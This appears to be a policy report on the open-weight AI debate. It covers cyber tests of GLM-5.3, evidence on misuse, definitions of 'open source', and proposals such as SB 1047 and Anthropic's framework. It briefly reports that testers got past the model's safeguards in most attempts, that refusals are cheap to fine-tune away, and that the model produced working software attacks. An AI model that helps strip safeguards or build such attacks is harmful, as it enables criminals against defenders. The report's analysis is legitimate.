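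The trial's greatest limitation as evidence about open weights is its age. Participants used closed models without filters, which are a reasonable substitute for open ones. But if the best open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, those available in late 2026 are much more capable than any the participants used. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who already have the bench skills that the novices lacked. Researchers should repeat it with newer models and more people.

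### GLM-5.3 and computer security

Testers can measure hacking ability more easily than biological danger, because they can let a model attack software in an isolated system and see whether it succeeds. The most important recent case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced in August 2026.

Z.ai was the first to warn about its own model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay, Z.ai would test and strengthen its controls, and selected security partners could use the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a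 reason for such a delay.

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to approved defenders five months earlier. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

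Those rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The effective sample is probably smaller than 410, because Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says the benchmark has 41 tasks, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten tries at each. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the two models are comparable at this kind of work, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 is as capable at every stage of a real attack.

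Anthropic's internal test is a better measure of marginal risk because it included an open model that was already public. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, whereas its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that the other open models in the test also scored zero. So the release added a capability that attackers could not get from those models, though four successes are too few to estimate how much it added.

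The safeguards were easy to remove. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Some of the protections Z.ai had announced, such as monitoring and screening of risky requests, do not come with the downloaded weights.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a separate assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, before Anthropic's. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to a government that competes with China.

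Estimates of the lag depend on the tests. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

The security company Irregular tested longer attacks, in which a model has to complete several dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and it refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the scenarios were not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in another Irregular test, which required models to find flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training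 in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It may therefore be worse at discovering new flaws than its score on that test suggests.

None of these published results includes a control group of human attackers working without the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without models such as Mythos. That weakens the claim that the models make new attacks possible, but not the claim that they make attacks cheaper. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. A fair comparison would need the cost of the same job for a skilled person without AI and for someone using an older open model.

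Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Irregular's findings. Outside commentators have interpreted the evidence differently. Ahmed was sceptical of Anthropic's report, partly because of the company's commercial interests and partly because running GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concluded that the model had "lent both sides credibility". Its abilities support fears about open release, while Z.ai's delay suggests that an open developer can give defenders a head start, though two weeks is short for organisations that take months to install updates.

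### A checklist for citations

The same few faults recur in arguments for and against limits, and a reader can check for most of them in a few minutes.

| Fault | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Did anyone attempt the same task without the model? | The two chatbot experiments of 2023 |
| Unpublished data | Can outsiders see the method and results? | Anthropic's 150 hours of expert testing |
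| Old results presented as current | Which models did the researchers test, and when? | Using the trial by Hong and colleagues to judge the models of late 2026 |
| Many citations to one source | Do the footnotes lead back to the same experiment? | The policy papers that relied on the student exercise |
| A missing caveat | Did the original researchers express a doubt that the person citing them left out? | Reporting Irregular's code-analysis results without mentioning remembered code |
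| "No significant difference" read as "no difference" | How wide is the interval? | Quoting 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that AI gives no help |
| A conclusion wider than the evidence | Did the test cover the same task, users and outcome as the claim? | Treating success on ExploitBench as a forecast of real attacks |

A fault in a citation does not make the claim false. It means that the claim needs other support.

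In support of limits, Fasano and colleagues state that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". The evidence is recent and includes comparisons with earlier open models and with protected closed ones. Anthropic published its success rates, and because the weights are public, CAISI and Irregular could examine the model. Their results support the claim that it is unusually capable for an open model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge the main caveat, which is that defenders can benefit.

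The weak point in Anthropic's claim is the word "significantly". Tests in isolated systems show what the model can do, but not how many criminals would use it, how much time it would save them or how many attacks would succeed against defended networks. The claim is therefore well supported as a statement about available capabilities. Citing it as evidence of a coming wave of successful attacks would require more support, such as records of actual break-ins and an account of what the attackers could have done with older tools.

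Supporters of open release often cite the investigation at Hugging Face as evidence that openness improves security. The investigation is recent and well documented, but it is a single case with no comparison, so it cannot support a general conclusion.

Large gains for defenders do not always require open release. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic never published, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This figure comes from Anthropic, which ran the early-access programme, and it counts vulnerabilities found, not fixed. The programme also helped only the organisations that Anthropic admitted.

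To establish that openness improves security overall, researchers would have to measure the gains to both defenders and attackers. They could compare how quickly similar organisations find and repair their flaws with and without access to an open model. They would also have to measure how much faster attackers exploit flaws with the same model, and subtract the resulting damage. The Hugging Face case covers only one side, and Anthropic's tests mostly cover the other.

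## How do labels and analogies shape the debate?

Much of the debate about open weights relies on labels and comparisons that are not based on experiments. The most common label is "open source". When Meta published the weights of its Muse Glimmer models in August 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) used "open-weight" in its headline and "open-source" in its first sentence. A presenter on PBS also called Muse Glimmer open-source, and said that anyone could download it, modify it and use it as they liked.

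### What "open source" means for AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

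The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. If a developer trained a model on medical records that it cannot legally share, it must describe them in detail instead. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, calls this definition "terrible". He argues that the training data is a model's source code, so a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Schneier's standard suits people who want to know why a model behaves as it does, while the OSI's also allows models in fields such as medicine to count as open source.

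Most of the well-known downloadable models fail even the OSI's definition. Its volunteers tested existing models against it, and five passed, including Google's T5 and OLMo, from the research institute AI2. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both. These models are now old, and the OSI says the results are not certifications.

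The trend since then has been away from openness. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025. The share that met the full OSI definition was probably lower, because the annotators' test did not require open code or an open licence.

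Calling open-weight models "open source" can make them more appealing. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that these models benefit from the good reputation of open-source software while offering few of its advantages. He compares publishing weights to handing over a cake without the recipe. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI similarly argues in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that the word "open" suggests a model is trustworthy. He calls the release of weights alone "open distribution".

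*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that there can also be a legal benefit, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules. A model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the OSI's definition of open source.

The label is also useful in arguments about regulation. Calling a limit on models like Kimi K3 a limit on "open source" makes listeners think of Linux and Firefox, which the limit would not affect.

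Confusing "open source" with "open weight" matters more for some claims than others. It doesn't affect the claim that criminals can download a model and remove its refusals, because the weights are public in both cases. But the difference is crucial to the claim that outsiders can check how the developer built the model.

### Openwashing, and users who accept partial openness

Critics accuse some developers of "openwashing", which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) defines as marketing models as "open source" despite their restrictive licences. Meta's Llama models are the usual example, because their licences restrict some uses and exclude some competitors. According to *MusGO* (2025), some advocates of open data make the same charge against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, because it does not require developers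 to share their training data.

Muse Glimmer is a less clear case. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Meta released only the model's weights, but under what Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, calls a true open-source licence with no commercial restrictions. The usual complaint about Llama's licence therefore does not apply, but the complaint about missing data does. Marcus accuses Mark Zuckerberg of a "bait and switch" for praising open source and then releasing something else a few weeks later, though he admits that Zuckerberg used the right term for the release itself. Journalists caused at least part of the confusion.

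Many users know exactly what is missing and don't mind. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They then closely read heavily discussed posts from the 23 most relevant topics. One researcher labelled the recurring ideas, and the whole team discussed the results.

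Two kinds of "purists" agree that the term "open source" needs a strict meaning but disagree on what it should be. One group wants everything needed to rebuild the model to be open, including the data. The other thinks it is enough to publish the code that runs the model, and argues that software licences never required a program's pictures and icons to be open and that weights are similar assets.

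"Pragmatists" care more about what they can do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain it, whereas the weights are immediately useful. Others said the commercial limits in restrictive licences were far above anything they would ever earn. They worried that pedantry about definitions would discourage companies from releasing anything.

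Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more precise about what they call openwashing. Their study is good evidence that the looser usage can be sincere and well informed. It cannot show how common each view is, because they selected busy discussions from a single forum of enthusiasts and report inconsistent totals for their final sample (134 posts in one place, 124 in another). A legislator who hears "open source" on television also knows much less than these users about what a release leaves out.

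### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter published by Microsoft correctly uses the term "open weights" throughout, but it begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors' software now supports most of the internet. It later argues that open-source software showed that transparency can be safer than secrecy, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

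The Open Source Initiative itself warns that comparisons between AI and software are "rarely productive". Comparing open-weight models to open-source software works well for cost and independence, because a company can run either on its own machines, adapt it and keep using it if the supplier changes its mind. The comparison is much less reliable for security.

A programmer can read the source code of Linux and work out what it will do, but, as OpenForum Europe points out, people cannot understand a model just by looking at its weights. They also cannot tell from the weights alone whether the answers to a benchmark were in the training data, or what that data contained about biological weapons. *If open source is to win, it must go public* goes too far in claiming that outsiders can only observe outputs, since researchers who have a model's weights can also study its internal workings and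 retrain it.

A model is also harder to repair than ordinary software, because it has no faulty line of code to correct. The Open Source Initiative concluded that fixing a faulty AI system properly requires the training code and all the data that can legally be shared, as well as the weights. With only the weights, people can fine-tune a model to behave better, but they cannot remove the Reddit posts from its training data and retrain it, to use Marcus's example.

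Even a perfect fix for an open-weight model might not reach the copies that most need it, because nobody can recall old copies. The same is true of Linux, but most people who run Linux want security fixes because the flaws put them in danger. If a model's flaw is that it helps people make weapons, the people who would use it that way are the least likely to want the fix.

The claim that many reviewers find more faults holds up better, as the outside tests of GLM-5.3 showed. But testers can only try examples, and however many good answers they get, the model may still give a bad answer to a question they didn't ask. Software reviewers can read every line of code, though they miss flaws too.

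Finally, someone who wants to misuse a capable model only has to remove its refusals, because the ability is already there, whereas someone who wants to turn a copy of Linux into a weapon has to write the harmful part. A closer comparison would be Metasploit, an open-source hacking tool that both security testers and criminals use. Supporters of open weights could fairly point out that the software industry tolerates it. However, Metasploit mainly exploits known flaws, which software companies can fix, while a strong enough model could find new ones or help with biological weapons.

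The comparison is therefore most convincing for flaws that hurt the model's user, such as a weakness that lets a malicious website take control of an AI assistant, and least convincing for abilities that let the user harm others.

### Printing presses, locked-up weapons and outlaws

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI to the printing press at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. He said the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted the press, but it brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he was criticising Anthropic and other safety-focused companies, and used the phrase "medieval obscurantist" for people who would block AI because they think it dangerous. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) instead connects the comparison to the American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's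 models. Those models were closed, so in that context the comparison supports wide access to AI but not necessarily the publication of weights.

LeCun is right that authorities have wrongly feared the spread of knowledge before. His comparison relies on his view that language models spread knowledge and do not generate it. If so, a model might be little more dangerous than a good library. But a book cannot carry out its own instructions, whereas GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software in tests. LeCun also chose a technology that turned out well. Someone on the other side could choose enriched uranium, and neither example would show which one AI resembles. LeCun does accept some limits. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Most of the dispute is about when a safety measure starts to block the spread of knowledge.

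Supporters of limits prefer to compare models to weapons. In *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated*, Lanzos points out that people lock up weapons at home and that treaties restrict nuclear technology and chemical weapons. These examples show that societies sometimes restrict access to dangerous things before anyone misuses them, but calling a particular model a weapon assumes that it is dangerous enough to restrict, which the examples do not establish.

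Weapons are also made to do harm, while most people use models for ordinary work. Lanzos's best example is export controls on chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. A supplier can check each customer and sell only to those with a good reason, much as a developer could vet researchers. But a factory uses up the chemicals it buys, while one dishonest customer could copy a model and share it with everyone.

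Opponents of limits also compare AI to guns. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander attributes to them the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which adapts an old one from the American gun-rights movement. The Next Web argues more soberly that restricting capable models only takes the capability away from people who follow the rules.

This is the futility argument again, so it is strong against a ban on using public models but weaker against a limit on releasing more capable ones. The slogan also exaggerates what law-abiding people would lose, because a limit on publishing weights would not outlaw AI. They could still use closed models, though on the developers' terms.

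### Words that assume the conclusion

Some of the most quoted phrases in the debate contain an argument that the speaker has not made.

| Phrase | Used by | What it leads people to infer | What it leaves unargued |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Premature restrictions" | The July letter | Governments should not limit open models now | That it is too early, and how anyone would know when it no longer was |
| "Protectionist bans" | Amodei | The bans under discussion would serve American companies, not security | That this is what the bans are for |
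| Models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" | Amodei | Anthropic supports open-weight models in general | Which capabilities are dangerous, and whether the best open models lack them |
| "Dystopian hellscape" | Dean Ball of OpenAI | The success of open weights would end in disaster | That open weights lead to state-run AI, and that state-run AI would be terrible |

Nobody favours a restriction they consider premature, because the word means "too early". The sentence in the letter is also ambiguous. It could mean that all restrictions would be premature now, or only that governments should avoid the ones that are, so companies that disagreed about this could all sign it.

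Amodei's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) uses "protectionist bans" to refer to proposals to stop American companies from using Chinese models. Such a ban would help some American developers, but officials and congressional committees also gave security reasons for it, so helping industry may not be its purpose. The adjective also lets Amodei reject this kind of ban without saying whether he would support a ban on publishing a model that failed a safety test.

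Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says Amodei's praise for models without dangerous capabilities is also ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that expectation was right, his praise would soon no longer apply to the best open models. Two months after his statement, Anthropic found in its own tests that GLM-5.3 was comparable to a model the company had considered too dangerous for general release.

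Ball was talking about economics when he used the phrase "dystopian hellscape", though it sounds like a prediction of crime or war. In the full passage, quoted in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, the hellscape is "full AI communism", which he considers one probable result of a world dominated by open-weight models. By this he means that the state would provide AI as public infrastructure, as he says China proposes. He adds that every supporter of open weights he has met eventually concedes that things will end there.

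cloudmagazin (2026) explains the reasoning behind this. Ball thinks that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do, but slow its development. If a free competitor soon matches every leading model, investors have little reason to spend billions on the next one. Presumably only the state would then pay for it.

The first part of this argument is plausible, since developers of open models capture little of the value they create. But companies might still publish weights to sell chips, cloud computing or other products, and the state can subsidise something without owning it. Some supporters of open weights want public infrastructure, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* shows, but the July letter's signatories want more private competition. Amodei uses Ball's term "public good" as praise. Economists use it for something that many people can share without using it up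 and that is hard to keep anyone from using. The definition applies whoever pays, so the term has no necessary connection with communism.

### "Safety testing" or "a licence to publish"?

The two sides can also describe the same rule so differently that it sounds like two policies. Amodei asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the programmer Xe Iaso (2026) quotes this request and accuses Anthropic of advocating "what amounts to a ban on open-weights models". Lanzos, who favours strict control, openly asks for "licensed access".

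Suppose a law requires developers to have their most capable models tested, and forbids them to publish any model that fails. A supporter can truthfully call this safety testing. An opponent can truthfully call it a licence to publish, since no developer may publish such a model without passing. The first description leaves out the government's power to say no. The second leaves out the possibility that most models would pass easily. A neutral description would state who has to do what, and what happens next:

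> The developer of a model above [a stated level of capability] must have [a named body] test it for [named dangers] before publishing its weights or selling access to it. If the model fails, [a stated consequence] follows.

The last gap matters most, because how it is filled determines whether the rule is a transparency duty or a restriction. Iaso's description would fit only a restriction with a test that no open-weight model above the threshold could pass, such as one requiring safeguards that users could not remove. Amodei doesn't fill this gap, so Iaso's description is a guess.

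## Do the people who want limits oppose open source?

Iaso's complaint about Anthropic is a recent version of an older accusation that people who want limits on release oppose open source itself. In his 2023 letter *Keep Open Source Free!*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote that he was surprised by how much time he and others had to spend persuading governments not to "outlaw, or make impractical" the open release of advanced AI. At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal. In August, David Sacks called a proposed standards body for AI a "Trojan horse" that could end with open models being "shut off", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

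All three men use "open" or "open source" to include open-weight models, but they make different claims. LeCun describes companies' aims, while Sacks predicts where a rule would lead, whatever its drafters want. Ng's phrase covers both a law that forbids open release and one that makes it impractical.

The accusation therefore confuses what a person intends with what their proposal says and what it would do. Someone who likes open models may draft a rule that none of them can satisfy, and opponents may support a rule that doesn't affect open models. A person's record over several years is some evidence of their intent, but only the wording of a proposal shows what it requires, and its effect depends on who could comply.

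### How a rule can ban open release without mentioning it

A law might require developers to withdraw any capable AI model within a day if a serious flaw appears. The legislators may have been thinking of car recalls and never considered open weights. A company can withdraw a closed model by switching off a server, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of published weights, so it could obey the law only by not publishing them.

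A duty to monitor users or keep a model's safeguards in place after release effectively rules out open release, because an open developer can do neither. An open developer can test a model and publish the results, but this costs money, and a test that Google can easily afford might stop a university from releasing anything. Exempting small developers deals with that problem, but a large developer still could not comply with a duty to recall a model it has openly published.

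*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay published by the research company Answer.AI, suggests that lawmakers could avoid bans of this kind simply by regulating the deployment of models, not their release. Deployment means putting a model to use, for example in a chat service. The essay points out that big technology companies mostly deploy their models without releasing them, so a law aimed at release would barely affect them. Ng and LeCun make a similar distinction between the technology and its applications.

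This would protect open developers, but it has the same weakness as Buytaert's division of responsibility. A criminal who runs a downloaded model at home is also deploying it, but will not apply for approval.

### What advocates of limits have asked for

Some AI safety groups have proposed rules that would have stopped the release of models people were already using. In January 2024 1a3orn, the blogger who audited the biology citations, compiled a list of such proposals, which the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024) reproduced. Three of the proposals set numerical thresholds, and all three use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

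| Organisation | Models covered | Consequence for open release |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | More than 10^23 training operations, or about 80 billion parameters, or over 70% on MMLU | A set of duties that 1a3orn says would have amounted to a ban |
| Center for AI Policy | More than 3 × 10^24 operations, or over 85% on MMLU | No open release |
| The Future Society | 10^23 to 10^26 operations, or 68% to 88% on MMLU | The developer must be able to withdraw the model, and must monitor it continuously |

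Llama 2 would have been above the lowest of these thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Llama 2's largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

That is about eight times the threshold in the Center for AI Safety's proposal. Few people now regard Llama 2 as dangerous, and researchers have used it heavily, including for work on safety. As 1a3orn points out, a test of general knowledge is also a strange way to measure danger, because a model can score well on it without helping an attacker.

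Of the three proposals, The Future Society's most clearly amounts to a ban, since nobody can withdraw or continuously monitor published weights. The case against the Center for AI Safety is weaker, because 1a3orn does not specify which of the Center's proposed duties an open model could not meet. But the list is enough to refute the claim that safety groups only ever wanted to restrict a few future models.

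Some advocates of limits were also clearly targeting open models, rather than proposing general rules that happened to cover them. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, called for government action to prevent the release of Llama 2. The Future Society described Meta's release of Llama as a "particularly egregious case of misuse".

Alexander describes the same movement very differently in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He says that most AI safety organisations have "remained quietly neutral" and that he knows of none that make opposition to open weights central to their campaigning. A few have proposed policies that would end open weights, but he says they regard this as collateral damage.

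Alexander belongs to this movement and 1a3orn is one of its critics, but neither surveyed it. 1a3orn called the list partial and said that some groups were not seeking bans, while Alexander said he might be out of date and asked readers to tell him of exceptions. Both could be right, because the list covers proposals made by January 2024 and Alexander was writing two and a half years later. Groups may have changed their minds in that time, or decided that they would lose on this issue.

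The second possibility matters to people who rely on open models. Alexander is neutral partly because he thinks a campaign now would fail, so supporters of open weights can't count on people like him to defend them later. He does say that campaigners who back a policy that is good for other reasons but harms open weights should admit the harm.

People outside safety groups have also wanted limits. Ng's letter mentions Americans who feared that foreign adversaries would use open models for military or economic advantage, and who were willing to slow down open releases to prevent it. The officials who considered banning Chinese models in 2026 had similar concerns. Such people may not object to open models from American companies.

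### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how a bill's effect can change while the argument about it stays the same. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or of similar ability, and it required developers to be able to shut their models down. The original definition of a shutdown included all copies and derivatives on machines in a person's custody or control, but it didn't make clear that this person had to be the developer. Read broadly, the bill would have effectively banned releasing the weights of covered models, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's machines.

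Opponents focused on this requirement and on the new regulator. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* lists "shutdown capability for models" among the demands of a bill that he thought would stifle open source. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he objected that a small, unelected Frontier Model Division could charge developers fees and change the computing threshold for overseeing fine-tuned models. He added that even small teams might have to hire an auditor to check that they met an ambiguous standard. Many open-source contributors have no revenue to pay for auditors or lobbyists, so he expected the bill to shut them out.

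The legislature addressed much of this criticism before it passed the bill. It limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. It added a second condition for coverage, a training cost above $100 million, which excluded small teams. In August it removed the Frontier Model Division, although a new board would still have helped to update the thresholds. Wiener and his allies could then fairly say that the bill did not ban open source.

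The bill would still have restricted some open releases. The final version required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified versions of it caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became responsible for the result; otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the publisher of an open-weight model would have had to plan for strangers doing it.

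The bill would have required little more than testing and paperwork for a model with no dangerous abilities. But a company would have found it hard to justify publishing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people once its refusals were removed. The bill was therefore a conditional restriction, and its strictness would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable care". That uncertainty might also have deterred some lawful releases.

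SB 1047 would have had little immediate effect. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of that summer, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the bill's threshold. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, his main objection was that it regulated models by size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. So the veto doesn't confirm that the bill was a ban on open source.

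### What happens to an open model that fails Anthropic's test?

Amodei wrote in his July statement, published by Anthropic, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." This is accurate as a description of what the company has asked for. Its published proposals contain no ban on open-weight models as a category, and 1a3orn's list does not include Anthropic. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees that Anthropic has not called for a ban, but adds that a wealthy laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team.

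The statement does not cover what would happen if an open model failed the mandatory test. Alexander criticizes Amodei for not addressing open models with dangerous abilities and leaving readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on a June essay in which Amodei argued that the government should have the legal power to stop dangerous deployments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal, which also calls for independent testing but would not let the evaluator block anything.

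The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most universities and start-ups would be exempt. An agency could act if an assessment found that a company's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their active safeguards. Anthropic offers several enforcement options, including one that would require the agency to go to court, and says governments could begin with something milder.

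The framework never mentions open-weight models, and several of its provisions would work very differently for them.

| Provision | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk with active safeguards in place | Filters and monitoring count in the model's favour | Only protections that users cannot remove should count |
| Stop deploying new models until the violation is corrected | The developer can strengthen the filters for every user | The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies remain |
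| In extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use | The developer can cut off users | Nobody can cut off people who have the weights |
| Report unauthorised, malicious changes to the weights | An outsider would normally have to break in first | Anyone can make such changes, and whether they are "unauthorised" may depend on the licence |

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both of which could help someone make a biological weapon if their safeguards were removed. The company with the closed model shows the evaluator that its filters block such requests, and the model passes. The company with the open model has trained it to refuse them, but the evaluator finds that a few hours of fine-tuning removes the refusals. The model fails, and the agency can then require the company to keep the weights private.

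The remedies are harsher if the evaluator discovers the danger only after publication. On a literal reading, the agency could bar the company from deploying more covered models until the company had corrected the violation, which it could never fully do. Anthropic may not have intended this, and a regulator might accept a safer replacement as a correction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility before every open release.

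Anthropic also wants the agency to hold all models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". Supporters of limits can defend the different results in the example, but they can't fairly say such a rule treats both kinds of model alike in practice.

Even so, the proposal is not a ban on open models in general. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss stayed below the company's danger threshold even after harmful fine-tuning, so an open model can pass a demanding test. A developer whose model failed could remove dangerous material from the training data and try again, or give the weights only to vetted researchers. Whether a model passes depends mostly on the threshold, which Mishcon de Reya thinks AI companies should not set alone. But as models improve, more of the leading ones are likely to have abilities that are acceptable only behind filters. The same rule could therefore affect hardly any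 open models in its first year and all the leading ones a few years later.

In August Amodei wrote on X that he wanted rules that addressed the particular dangers of open-weight models but would still "leave room" for them, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). This is some evidence of his intentions, and it goes further than the July statement by acknowledging that open models may need rules suited to them. It still does not settle whether some open models should stay unpublished even when an equally capable closed model could be sold. A direct answer would be yes, which is defensible and follows from Anthropic's own framework.

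### Is a voluntary standard a Trojan horse?

Sacks was responding to proposals such as one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the body he proposed, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and the government supervises. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception.

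Sacks expects the voluntary standard to become law and regulators to then apply the same requirements to open and closed models, including some that only closed models can meet. "Once you release an open model into the world, you can't roll it back," he said. He argues from this that a common standard would be unfair. Supporters of limits begin their case with the same point but conclude that open models need more care.

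For his prediction to come true, the standard must become compulsory, failing it must prevent release, and open models must be unable to pass. Each step needs its own evidence, because the chance of all three can be much lower than the chance of any one. If, to use invented numbers, each step had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong, because Hassabis proposes them himself. He wrote that once the tests had proved effective, formal rules "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to open and closed models from any country. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that three days later the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same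 FINRA model. The Trojan horse comparison fits poorly, though, because Hassabis stated his plan openly.

At least one influential company has already moved from voluntary standards to calling for stronger regulation. Anthropic began publishing safety policies voluntarily in 2023. It later endorsed SB 53, a California bill that it said would make such transparency practices mandatory for developers of the most powerful models, and called the bill a foundation to "build upon". By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed the power to block deployments.

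Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a framework for "voluntary" oversight. Ten days later, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls.

There is much less evidence for the third step. The models that the government restricted in June were closed. American policy has repeatedly spared open ones. The 2025 export rule left them uncontrolled, and in August the White House decided not to test Chinese open-weight models under its voluntary framework. SB 53 requires disclosure and does not forbid open release. Opponents of limits forced large changes to SB 1047 and then defeated it, so bills that threaten open models can be stopped.

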